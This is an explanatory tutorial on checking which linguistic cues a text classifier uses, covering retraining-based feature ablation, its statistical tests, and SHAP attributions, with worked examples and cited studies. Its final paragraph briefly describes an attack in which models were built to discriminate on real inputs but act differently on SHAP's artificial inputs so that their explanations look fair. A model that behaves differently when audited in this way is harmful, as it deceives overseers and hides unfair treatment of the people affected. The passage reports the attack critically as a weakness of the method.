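# Checking whether a text classifier relies on the cues a linguist expects, using feature ablation and SHAP attributions

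## What it means for a classifier to rely on a linguistic cue

A text classifier is a program that sorts language into categories. It might sort nouns by grammatical gender, sentences by difficulty, or documents by author. It learns from labelled examples, usually without being told which properties of the text to use. Linguists often have firm views about which properties should matter. To find out whether a trained classifier depends on those properties, researchers mostly use one of two checks. Feature ablation removes part of the input and retrains the classifier without it. SHAP divides each prediction among the inputs using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory.

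In an invented language with two genders, most feminine nouns end in *-a* and most masculine nouns do not. The extra letter makes feminine nouns about one letter longer on average. The article is *la* before a feminine noun and *lo* before a masculine one, but both become *l'* before a vowel, which hides the gender. A classifier receives the last letter, article and length of each of 1,000 nouns, half of them feminine. After training, it classifies 90% of them correctly, but that accuracy alone doesn't show which of the three cues it uses.

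Two classifiers can rely on different cues and still get the same score. Suppose that 100 of the nouns break the ending rule. A classifier that uses only the ending gets the other 900 right. Suppose also that 200 nouns follow *l'*, half of them feminine, and that a classifier that uses only the article always predicts "masculine" after *l'*. It gets those 100 feminine nouns wrong and the other 900 nouns right. One way to tell the two classifiers apart is to test them on a made-up noun whose signals conflict, such as *lo tarma*, which the ending classifier labels feminine and the article classifier labels masculine. This works when each classifier follows one simple rule, but real classifiers combine dozens or thousands of inputs, which makes it much less clear what "using" a cue means.

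### Cues, features and scores

A *cue* is a linguistic property that an expert considers decisive for a classification, such as a word ending. A *feature* is a number or category computed from the text and given to the classifier. In the invented language, the feature "last letter" captures the ending cue almost perfectly. Other cues are harder to capture. Chatterjee, Schöffel and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*, studied how nouns that were neuter in Latin became masculine or feminine in medieval Occitan, a Romance language of southern France. To include word stress, they estimated its position from syllable weight, and they treat the result as approximate. A feature that measures a cue only roughly is a *proxy*.

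An *embedding* is a long list of numbers, called a vector, that a pretrained network produces to represent a word or text. No single number in it has a linguistic name. *Word embedding and neural network on grammatical gender* (2020) describes a classifier that predicts the gender of Swedish nouns from such vectors. The information in a vector depends on the training text. In an experiment in *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings* (2019), a classifier using embeddings trained on ordinary inflected text predicted the gender of inanimate nouns up to 30 points better than always guessing the more common gender. It generally did worse than that guess when the context words in the training text had their inflections removed. Agreement on the surrounding words had apparently supplied the gender. So a classifier that never receives the article as a feature may still get the article's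 information through an embedding.

Researchers score a classifier on examples left out of its training data. In ten-fold *cross-validation*, they split the data into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, repeat this until each part has been the test set once, and report the average score. Old texts spell the same noun in several ways. If one spelling is in the training parts and another is in the test part, the classifier can get the test example right because it has memorized the noun. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore keep all spellings of a lemma (a dictionary word) in the same part.

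Accuracy, the share of right answers, flatters a classifier when one class is common. Masculine nouns outnumber feminine ones by about two to one in the Occitan data, so a program that always answered "masculine" would be right 67% of the time. *Macro-F1* corrects for this. For each class, precision is the share of the nouns with that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of the nouns in that class that the classifier found. The F1 score combines them:

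F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The always-masculine program has a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1 for the masculine class, which gives an F1 of 0.80. It finds no feminine nouns, so its F1 for the feminine class is 0. Its macro-F1, the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, is 0.40.

### Three kinds of classifier

Some classifiers take only named features as input. Wong and Tanner (2026), in *Analyzing Traditional and Neural Approaches to Multilingual Readability Assessment*, trained several of these to grade sentences on the six-level European scale for language learners. The features were counts and ratios, such as the number of characters or adjectives in a sentence. For English, they started with 211 features and cut them to 59 by keeping one from each cluster of strongly correlated features. A linguist can decide which cue, if any, each of the 59 features is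 supposed to measure.

Hybrid classifiers combine named features with embeddings. The word-level Occitan classifiers, for example, receive word endings, syllable counts, lengths and the stress proxy along with a pretrained embedding of each word. Only the named features can be interpreted directly, and it is harder to judge whether a classifier relies on them because the embedding may well encode the word's ending too.

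Some networks read raw text. In *Grammatical gender in Swedish is predictable using recurrent neural networks* (2023), the input is only the noun's sequence of characters, with no separate feature for the ending. If the network uses endings, it learned to distinguish them during training. An analyst has to decide which characters count as the ending before removing it or measuring its contribution.

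### Three meanings of "relies on"

The statement "the classifier relies on the ending" can be about one trained model, the task, or the language. One of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

As a claim about the trained model, "the classifier relies on the ending" means that changing the ending while holding everything else fixed changes at least some predictions. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines the absence of this dependence exactly. A feature is functionally irrelevant to a model *f* if some function *g* of the remaining features gives the same output as *f* on every possible input. Endings are functionally irrelevant to the article-only classifier because changing them never changes its output.

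In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) define a closely related quantity, *model reliance*, which measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. They scramble the feature, so that each example carries a value from some other example, and divide the model's expected error after scrambling by its expected error before. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the error.

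SHAP addresses the claim about the trained model because it explains the output of one finished model. The choice of SHAP version matters, though. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out body mass index. One version of SHAP, which breaks the correlations between features, gave body mass index a value of zero. Another version, which preserves the correlations, gave it some of the credit, although the model had never received it. Chen and colleagues defend both versions for different purposes, but someone who wants to know which features a particular model uses needs the version that breaks the correlations.

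The claim about the task is that no classifier could do as well without the information. In the invented language, the best rule uses the article wherever it shows gender, and the ending after *l'*. If the exceptions to the ending rule are spread evenly, the best rule gets 980 nouns right: 800 from the article and 180 of the remaining 200 from the ending. Removing either cue alone lowers the best possible result to 900. Losing the ending therefore lowers the best possible accuracy by eight percentage points, even though the article-only classifier ignores the ending.

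A model can also depend on a feature that it doesn't need for accurate prediction. If a model receives the same measurement under two names and averages them, it depends on both copies, because changing either one alone changes the output. Yet a model trained with only one copy could predict equally well. Raskutti and colleagues use this case to separate functional relevance from a feature's predictive value, which they define as the lowest expected error that a class of models can reach without the feature, minus the lowest it can reach with it.

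Ablation with retraining estimates that difference, so it addresses the task but is a poor guide to the original model. Fisher and colleagues point out that the procedure compares two models and so does not measure how far either relies on the feature. They call what it does measure *algorithm reliance*, because the two models share a training procedure.

Even as evidence about the task, a retrained score depends on the quality of the learner. Raskutti and colleagues construct an outcome that equals the square of one feature and supply that square as a second feature. The second feature adds no information, but a linear model does worse without it because such a model cannot compute the square from the first. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, distinguish importance in a fitted model from importance in the population that produced the data.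 They prove that the two converge when the learner, both with and without the feature, approaches the best possible predictor fast enough. In their simulations, the two agreed most closely when the learner suited how the data were generated. With a small corpus and a single kind of network, it is safer to conclude from an ablation that this learner does worse without the feature than that the task requires it.

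The remaining claim, that the cue determines the category, is about the language. Corbett's *Systems of Gender Assignment* gives an example of such a rule from Qafar, a language of Ethiopia and Djibouti. Nouns for males are masculine and nouns for females are feminine. Any other noun is feminine if it ends in an accented vowel, like *karmà* "autumn", and otherwise masculine, like *gilàl* "winter". Meaning takes precedence over form, so *abbà* "father" is masculine despite its accented final vowel. Corbett finds languages that assign gender by meaning alone and languages that use both meaning and form, but none that use form alone.

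The article has no place in a rule that assigns gender to nouns. Kibort and Corbett's *Gender* defines gender as existing only where words outside the noun agree with it, so the article reveals a gender that the noun already has. It may be the best feature available to a classifier, but it doesn't explain how nouns get their gender. If the invented language never shortened its articles, the article would identify every noun's gender. Ablating the ending would then not change the classifier's performance, even though the ending assigns most nouns their gender.

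Neither check can establish this third claim. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) write in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* that methods for interpreting models can reveal associations in the world, but not causes without further assumptions. Measuring a cue's strength across a whole vocabulary also shows only association. *Predicting Declension Class from Form and Meaning* (Williams, Pimentel and colleagues, 2020) measured, in bits, how much a noun's form and meaning reveal about its declension class in Czech and German, and found a significant amount beyond what gender already reveals. This finding is about the languages rather than one classifier, but it is still an association. Chatterjee and colleagues say that their experiments do not test what drove the historical reassignment of the Latin neuters. Evidence about such causes has to come from elsewhere,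 for instance from nouns like *abbà*, where two possible rules conflict, or from how children acquire the system.

### Why a high score settles none of this

The two classifiers at 90% are a small example of the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the same data about equally well while relying on different information. Fisher and colleagues respond by studying all the models in a class whose error is within a set margin of a reference model's, and reporting the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among them. The feature is necessary for good performance within that class if even the lowest reliance is large, and dispensable if even the highest is small. For classifiers with 90% accuracy on the invented language, the lowest reliance on the ending is zero.

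A score of 98% would be more informative there, since no rule using only one of the features scores that high. But we can conclude this only if we know how well every alternative could do, and with real text nobody knows that beforehand. Finding out requires ablation, which means training the alternatives. A single score, however high, cannot establish what the task needs, because it includes no comparison with a classifier that lacked the feature. A classifier that used the article would also score very high without assigning any noun its gender.

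Readability grades depend on who does the grading, and Wong and Tanner warn that high accuracy on such labels may reflect surface patterns rather than whatever makes a text hard. A classifier meant to recognise translated text could likewise do well just by picking up on topics.

### Writing the expectation down first

Almost any ranking of features looks sensible in hindsight. Wong and Tanner report that the directions of their top features match linguistic intuition, and most plainly do. Longer words and longer sentences, for example, pushed predictions towards the harder levels. Another top feature was the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. A high ratio pushed predictions towards the easier levels in all five languages, although a linguist might well expect varied vocabulary to signal difficulty. Wong and Tanner explain that the ratio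 falls mechanically as sentences get longer, and a version corrected for length did push predictions towards harder levels in Arabic, Hindi and Russian. This is a good explanation, but a linguist who had predicted beforehand that a higher raw ratio would indicate harder text would have had to record the prediction as wrong before explaining why.

To make an expectation testable, the analyst writes down three things before looking at any result: the cue, the direction of its effect, and its expected rank among the others. It helps to name the feature that stands for the cue as well. For the invented language the list might look like this:

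| Cue | Feature | Expected direction | Expected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Article before the noun | *la* towards feminine, *lo* towards masculine | 1 |
| Ending | Last letter | *-a* towards feminine | 2 |
| None (control) | Number of letters | No effect once the ending is known | 3 |

A prediction about a cue needs to specify whether it is about the nouns that have the cue or the nouns in the class. In the Occitan data, nouns with the Latin ending *-um* overwhelmingly became masculine, but *-um* is also the most common ending among the nouns that became feminine, because so many neuters had it to begin with. The data can therefore support the prediction that most nouns in *-um* become masculine, but not the prediction that nouns that become feminine rarely end in *-um*.

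The analyst should also settle which of the three claims is being tested, because that decides what "no effect" means. Raskutti and colleagues recommend doing this before choosing a method, much as a statistician states a null hypothesis. The choice of claim also affects which columns of the table are useful. SHAP values have a sign, so the analyst can use them to test a direction, but ablation gives only the size of a drop and so can be used to test only rank. On the figures given earlier, ablating the article and ablating the ending would each cause a drop of eight points, and the predicted order would fail. This would be because a fifth of the nouns in the sample happen to follow *l'*, not because the linguist was wrong about the grammar. With fewer such nouns, the article would have come out ahead.

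## Removing one feature at a time and retraining

Leave-one-feature-out ablation applies the retraining check to each feature in turn. In the invented language, an analyst could train one classifier on all three features and another on only the article and the last letter, then subtract one score from the other, using the same nouns to test both. The result is misleading when something else changes between the two runs, or when the analyst draws too strong a conclusion from a small difference.

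### The procedure

With cross-validation, the steps are:

1. Divide the data into folds once and use the same folds in every run, keeping different spellings of a word together.
2. For each test fold, train a classifier with all the features on the other folds. Choose its settings, such as the penalty on large weights, without using the test fold.
3. Delete feature *j* from the training and test data.
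4. Choose the settings again and train a new classifier from scratch.
5. Score both classifiers on the test fold and subtract the second score from the first.
6. Average the differences over the folds, put feature *j* back and go on to the next feature.

As a formula:

drop(*j*) = score(all features) − score(all features except *j*)

A positive drop means that the classifier does worse without the feature, and a negative one that it does better.

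If the folds changed between runs, part of the difference would come from which nouns were in the test set. Step 4 matters because a penalty that suits 200 features may be too strong or too weak for 120, and part of the drop would then come from a bad setting. The same care applies to anything else computed from the data, such as the averages used to rescale features. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, require every such operation to exclude the examples used to measure performance. Neural networks start from random weights, so two runs on identical data can give different scores. Training each version several times and averaging the scores reduces this variation.

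Linguists often build dozens of features for one cue, and deleting one may change performance little because the others carry much the same information. Analysts therefore also delete a whole block of features at once, which can lower performance by much more than the sum of the drops from deleting each feature alone. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) criticizes one-at-a-time removal for missing the value of the group.

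In cumulative removal, the analyst deletes the block with the smallest drop and retrains, then deletes the block with the next smallest drop without putting the first back, and continues until one block is left. The last run measures how well the classifier does with that block alone. With eleven blocks this takes ten runs, whereas training on every possible combination would take 2,047.

### The statistical version

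Statisticians call a feature a covariate and know this procedure as leave-one-covariate-out inference, or LOCO. Lei and colleagues introduced it in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016). They train both models on one part of the data and compare them on each example in the rest. For an example with features *X* and outcome *Y*, the extra error from losing feature *j* is

Δⱼ = |*Y* − μ₋ⱼ(*X*)| − |*Y* − μ(*X*)|

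where μ is the model trained on all the features and μ₋ⱼ is the model trained without *j*. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) gives the same definition for any measure of error, including those for classification. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, the average of Δⱼ is exactly the drop in accuracy. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) notes that the definition extends easily to several features at once, which covers blocks.

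Comparing the two classifiers example by example lets the analyst estimate the uncertainty of the drop in accuracy. Suppose the analyst of the invented language collects 1,000 more nouns for testing and removes the number of letters, the control feature that was supposed to have no effect. The retrained classifier gets 31 nouns wrong that the full one got right, and gets 18 right that the full one got wrong. The drop is 13 nouns in 1,000, or 0.013. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the 1,000 per-noun differences divided by √1,000, or about 0.007. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.001 to 0.027, which includes zero, so the control may well have no effect.

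Lei and colleagues also suggest a sign test, which counts the directions of the differences and ignores their size. Here it would use only the 49 nouns that exactly one of the two classifiers got right. These split 31 to 18, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time if the feature made no difference.

Lei and colleagues generated 200 examples with 500 features, of which only five affected the outcome. A linear feature-selection method kept 17 features, including those five. They deleted each of the 17 in turn, repeated the cross-validation that chose the settings, and compared errors on the unused half of the data. The intervals for the change in error were well above zero for the five real features and close to zero for the other twelve. This was a favourable case because the features were independent of one another, which linguistic features seldom are.

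The confidence interval applies to the two models trained on that half of the data. It accounts for variation in the sample of test nouns but not in the sample of training nouns. It also requires a score that is an average over examples, such as accuracy. Macro-F1 is unsuitable because precision and recall depend on all the predictions together.

### How large a drop has to be

Few linguists have another thousand nouns available, so most use cross-validation and treat the folds as repeated measurements. Suppose the original 1,000 nouns form ten folds of 100, and removing the number-of-letters feature reduces the number of correctly classified nouns by 5, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and −2 in the ten folds. The mean drop in accuracy is again 0.013, and the ten differences have a standard deviation of 0.020. The standard error of the mean is 0.020/√10, or about 0.006, which gives a *t* of about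 2.1. This is below the 2.26 required for a two-sided test at the 5% level with ten folds.

Subtracting one classifier's score from the other's within each fold removes the effect of the fold's difficulty. Some folds contain harder nouns than others, which lowers both classifiers' scores and causes most of the spread in the raw scores. Many analysts would look at that raw spread instead, which can hide a real effect. For example, if both classifiers' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.04 between folds, treating them as unrelated would give a drop of 0.013 a standard error of 0.018 and a *t* of only 0.7, making the drop look like noise.

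The paired test errs in the other direction. It assumes that the ten differences are independent, but any two of the training sets share 800 of their 900 nouns. If those nouns happen to make the number of letters look useful, it will look useful in nearly every fold. O'Connell and Speiser (2026) explain in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* that the shared training data make the held-out results correlate. They also cite a proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that no estimator of the variance of K-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every kind of data.

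A common repair, due to Nadeau and Bengio, enlarges the variance. If *S*² is the variance of the *K* differences, the ordinary test uses *S*²/*K* as the variance of their mean, and the correction replaces it with

(1/*K* + *q*) × *S*²

where *q* is the size of the test set divided by the size of the training set, here 1/9. The standard error rises from 0.006 to 0.009 and *t* falls to 1.4. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) gives the algebra for judging this. The ordinary test understates the variance whenever the folds are positively correlated. With ten folds, the correction is exact if that correlation is 0.1 and too cautious if it is lower. Nobody knows the correlation in a given corpus, so the sensible course is to report both values.

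The result also depends on whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. Lei and colleagues test only whether the drop is greater than zero. The threshold for that one-sided test is 1.83, which the uncorrected 2.1 passes and the corrected 1.4 does not. An analyst can get either answer by choosing the test after seeing the result.

Testing many features makes false alarms more likely, so Lei and colleagues suggest dividing the significance level by the number tested. With three features, the two-sided threshold rises from 2.26 to about 2.93. Repeating the cross-validation with new random folds shows how much the result depends on the division into folds, but it solves none of these problems and adds no new nouns to the data. Baygin and colleagues likewise note that repetition adds no new patients to medical data.

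A feature may still matter when its drop fails the test. In the example, the uncorrected interval extends to 0.027, so the data are compatible with a loss of almost three points. Removing a cue that the original classifier uses heavily can also produce no drop if another feature carries the same information.

### Retraining or masking

Test-time masking takes less computation than retraining because the analyst keeps the trained classifier and blanks out part of its input. Since the model stays the same, this seems to suit the question of what one particular model relies on. But if the classifier was trained only on complete nouns, its output for a noun without its last letter is an arbitrary by-product of training, and accuracy may fall because the input is strange rather than because information is missing. Scrambling a feature, as Fisher and colleagues do to measure model reliance, avoids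 blanks but can still produce combinations that are rare or impossible in the language.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the problem can be for images. When they replaced a random 90% of each test image's pixels with a constant colour, their network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. So most of the information the first network needed was still in the images, and it failed mainly because they were unlike its training data.

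ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tests ways of ranking pixels by importance. It deletes the highest-ranked pixels from the training and test images, trains five new networks from scratch, and averages their accuracy. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly. In a small artificial test, only four of 16 features carried information, and a deliberately bad ranking put those four last. Without retraining, deleting features in that order lowered accuracy almost at once, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until the deletions reached the informative features.

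Like any method that retrains, ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the ranking, and accuracy may hold up until the last of several redundant inputs is removed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both limits. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later found that the benchmark persistently favours blurry rankings. Even so, a score after retraining is easier to interpret than one after masking without retraining, because the classifier has been trained on the kind of input it receives.

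The two procedures don't always disagree as badly as they did on images. *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs* (Karabüklü, Misra and colleagues, 2026) applied both to a model that translates American Sign Language into English. The model doesn't classify text, but the study is useful because linguists know which part of the signer conveys which information. The hands convey numbers and fingerspelling, for example, while a raised eyebrow can be the only sign of a yes-or-no question. For each video, the researchers checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the correct English sentence than to one with a small, relevant change, such as a different number. Guessing would score 0.50. They greyed out parts of the signer at test time, then trained new models without the face or with the hands alone.

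| Content | All channels | Face masked at test time | Retrained without the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Fingerspelling | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Negation | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Wh-questions | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Conditionals with hands and eyebrows | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

The first three rows agree well, and Karabüklü and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar input does not explain their masking results. The last two rows are harder to explain. Masking the face made almost no difference to questions with words like *who* or *when*, which suggests that the trained model hardly used it there. Yet the model trained without the face scored close to chance on these questions. For conditionals, training without the face raised the score by 19 points, a gain that losing a cue cannot explain. The study reports one set of scores for each retrained model, so some of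 these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs. Several runs per condition would show how large that variation is.

Retraining brought one result much closer to what linguistic theory predicts. On 50 conditionals marked only by the face and body, the original model scored 0.76 when given only the hands. A model trained on the hands alone scored 0.46, about what one would expect without the relevant cue. The original model may have scored well for another reason, such as a general bias toward sentences with *if*.

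### Ablating linguistic features in AI-text detection

El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) used block ablation on a large scale in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*. They trained a classifier that adds up 284 weighted features, grouped into eleven areas, to tell human writing from the output of 30 language models across ten kinds of text such as news, reviews and stories. They deleted each area in turn, retrained, and scored the result on two test sets. The first contained new texts of the same kinds by the same models. The second contained four new kinds of text, with machine versions by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol, neither of which had supplied training text. With all the features, macro-F1 was 83.2% on the first set and 81.1% on the second. The table gives the drops from these scores after features were removed, in percentage points.

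| Feature area | Number of features | Drop on familiar kinds | Drop on new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical richness | 3 | 14.3 | 23.6 |
| Information | 2 | 1.5 | −1.7 |
| Parts of speech | 18 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Surface | 6 | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| Psycholinguistic | 77 | 0.3 | −2.3 |
| Dependency | 47 | 0.2 | −1.3 |
| Emotion | 36 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Morphology | 58 | 0.1 | −2.9 |
| Semantic | 16 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
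| Readability | 2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Named entities | 19 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Three measures of lexical richness matter more than all the other features: the type-token ratio, the share of content words, and the number of words that occur only once in the whole data split. Removing 77 psycholinguistic features, such as ratings of how concrete words are, lowers the score by 0.3 points on familiar text.

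El Attar and colleagues used a single random seed, so the drops of a few tenths of a point have no error bars. They also kept the classifier's penalty setting fixed, so those drops may partly reflect a setting that no longer suited the remaining features. But the familiar test set has almost 60,000 texts, so the standard error of an accuracy score near 83% is only about 0.15 points if the texts are independent. The 14.3-point difference is certainly not sampling noise, and the drops for information and parts of speech probably aren't either.

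On new kinds of text, macro-F1 rises by 2.9 points when the morphological features are removed. This negative drop is evidence that the full classifier relied on those features, because removing features it ignored would have changed little. It had learned weights for them that did not suit the new texts. Some of the improvement may come from dialogue alone, where detection was by far the worst and where El Attar and colleagues say that removing morphological and information features helped.

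Cumulative removal gives stronger evidence for the same conclusion. On familiar text, a classifier using only lexical richness scored 78.0%, about five points below the full feature set. On the new kinds of text it scored 89.4%, eight points above the full set. The researchers got their best score there, 89.9%, after removing four areas. That score is somewhat optimistic because they chose the order of removal using ablation scores on the same texts. This problem affects the result for lexical richness alone less, since that area also ranked first by a wide margin on the familiar texts.

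The drop also varied with the model family that generated the text. When the classifier was trained and tested on one family at a time, removing lexical richness lowered the score by 9.5 points for FLAN-T5 but raised it slightly for OpenAI's models. When the training data excluded the test family, removing lexical richness lowered the score for every family, by 3 to 18 points.

It is less clear what the three features measure, because whether a word counts as unique depends on the other texts in the split as well as on the text it appears in. GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol continued the same human openings, so an unusual name that both repeat is unique for neither. Some of the 23.6 points could therefore come from how the researchers assembled the test set rather than from richer human vocabulary. Removing the three features one at a time would show how much depends on the count of unique words.

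### Drops that differ by class

A single drop in the overall score can hide a large loss in one class. Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo (2026), in *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment*, classified pairs of sentences by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A blonde woman is walking" entails "A person is walking". Their classifier has 17 features in two layers. The structural layer uses a database of word relations to check for synonyms, more general terms and opposites, and also accounts for negation. The distributional layer leaves out certain related words, then measures how closely the embeddings of the two sentences' remaining words match.

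| Features | Accuracy | F1, entailment | F1, contradiction | F1, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.828 | 0.783 | 0.812 | 0.854 |
| Without structural layer | 0.782 | 0.768 | 0.661 | 0.820 |
| Without distributional layer | 0.796 | 0.755 | 0.747 | 0.828 |

Deleting the structural layer lowers accuracy by 4.6 points, contradiction F1 by 15.1 and entailment F1 by only 1.5. Contradictions make up just 712 of the 4,906 test pairs, so the errors on them have little effect on accuracy. Macro-F1, which gives the three classes equal weight, falls by 6.7 points. A linguist would expect contradiction to be affected most, since opposites and negation are its clearest signs. For entailment, the order of the two layers is reversed, and deleting the distributional layer lowers F1 more.

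The researchers also divided the same 17 features into those computed from whole phrases and those computed from single words. Removing the word-level features reduced accuracy to 0.791. Torres-Moreno and colleagues call this the largest overall loss, although the loss from removing the structural layer is larger in their own figures. The word-level and structural blocks share five features, so their losses partly measure the same thing and should not be added or ranked as if they were separate.

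The drop also depends on which classes the task includes. In a version of the task without neutral pairs, deleting the distributional layer lowered accuracy by 0.3 points instead of 3.2, and the F1 for contradiction by 0.5 points instead of 6.5. The classifier apparently needed that layer to distinguish contradictions from neutral pairs, but not from entailments.

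## Dividing a prediction among features with Shapley values

Shapley values, unlike ablation, can describe a single prediction by a single trained classifier. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are the features, and the earnings are the difference they make to the classifier's output.

### Six orders for one noun

Suppose a classifier for the invented language gives the noun *la mirena* a 0.90 probability of being feminine. The classifier's output would be 0.50 with none of the noun's features, 0.80 with the ending alone, and 0.70 with the article alone. The noun's length makes no difference.

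Together the features raise the probability by 0.40, but the ending's share depends on its place in the order. If the ending comes first, it adds 0.30. If it comes after the article, it adds only 0.20, from 0.70 to 0.90. The Shapley value is the average over all the possible orders:

| Order | Ending adds | Article adds | Length adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending, article, length | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
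| Ending, length, article | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Length, ending, article | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Article, ending, length | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Article, length, ending | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Length, article, ending | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.25** | **0.15** | **0** |

The three averages sum to 0.40. Removing one feature at a time from the full input gives 0.20 for the ending and 0.10 for the article, which is the amount each adds when it comes last. These two amounts sum to only 0.30 because each cue can partly replace the other.

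The general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature *i* and *n* is the number of features. The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of features in the set. *v*(*S*) is the classifier's output when only the features in *S* are present, so the second bracket is the amount that *i* adds to them. An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every smaller whole number down to 1, and 0! counts as 1. The first bracket is the share of the *n*! orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. For the ending, the sum is ⅓ × 0.30 (no other feature present) + ⅙ × 0.30 (length) + ⅙ × 0.20 (article) + ⅓ × 0.20 (both), which is again 0.25.

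Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, list four properties that only this formula has in combination:

- Completeness: the values sum to the output with all the features minus the output with none.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if *v* is the sum of two functions, each feature's value is the sum of its values for the two.

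The first three are easy to accept. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) questions the fourth, which game theorists have described as "mathematically convenient". Without it, one could, for example, give zero to features that add nothing and split the total equally among the others, so that the ending and the article of *la mirena* would each get 0.20. The figure of 0.25 therefore depends partly on a convention.

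Under the dummy property, a feature that adds nothing gets a value of zero, but a feature with a value of zero may still change the output. If the ending raised the output by 0.20 when it was added before the article and lowered it by 0.20 when it was added after, its value would be zero. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives constructed cases in which a feature relevant to a prediction gets zero while an irrelevant one gets a nonzero value.

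### Filling in the absent features

A trained classifier usually needs a value for every input, so it has no output for "ending known, article unknown". One older solution was to train a separate classifier on every subset of the features, but like ablation, this does not describe the original model. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which keeps the original classifier and replaces the absent features with values from other examples, called the *background data*.

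There are two main ways to fill in the unknown features. *Independent filling* keeps the *-a* of *mirena*, copies the article and length from each background noun in turn, and averages the classifier's outputs. It does this even if the result is *lo mirena*. *Conditional filling* uses only values that occur with the known ones, so once the ending is *-a*, the article is nearly always *la* or *l'*. Many papers call the first method "marginal" or "interventional" and the second "observational".

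A very small model shows how much the two can differ. The model returns its first input and ignores the second, so *f* = *x*₁. In the data, *x*₂ always equals *x*₁ and both average 0. In the example to explain, both are 1. The model outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 on average when neither is.

With independent filling, *x*₁ alone gives an output of 1. If only *x*₂ is present, *x*₁ comes from the background and the output averages 0. So *x*₁ adds 1 in either order, and the values are (1, 0). With conditional filling, *x*₂ = 1 implies *x*₁ = 1, so *x*₂ alone also gives an output of 1. Whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so the values are (½, ½).

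Independent filling identifies the inputs the model uses, while conditional filling identifies the features that predict its output. A feature can predict the output perfectly even if the model never uses it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two methods agree only when the features are independent, which they seldom are in language.

Shapley values also depend on the background data. If every background noun ended in *-a*, independent filling would replace the ending of *mirena* with an identical one, and the ending would get a value of zero however heavily the classifier relied on it. With a background of masculine nouns, the values would instead explain why the output for *mirena* differs from the usual output for a masculine noun. For a general check of the classifier, a random sample of the training nouns is the more natural choice. A row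 of zeros is a poor substitute because the values then depend on how the features are coded. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a linear model in which being male gets a value of 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if it is coded as 1, although the two versions make identical predictions.

### The dispute over correlated features

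Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling. Because the conditional averages are hard to compute, they approximated them by assuming that the features are independent, which amounts to independent filling.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the supposed approximation is the right definition. They distinguish a property of something in the world from the number that a program receives. A noun's ending and article go together in the world, but an analyst can change one of the program's inputs and leave the others as they were. The values substituted for missing inputs should therefore not depend on the values of the inputs that are kept. On this view, any credit for *x*₂ in the example above is a mistake, and more accurate conditional estimates make SHAP worse. The argument requires no theory of how the features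 influence one another outside the computer.

The main objection is that independent filling tests the classifier on impossible inputs. Suppose a sentence's features include its word count, letter count and average word length. Independent filling can combine five words, 200 letters and an average word length of four. As with test-time masking, the output for such inputs may be arbitrary. Kumar and colleagues also point to an attack that exploits this problem. Its designers built models that discriminated illegally on real inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones, which made the explanations look fair.

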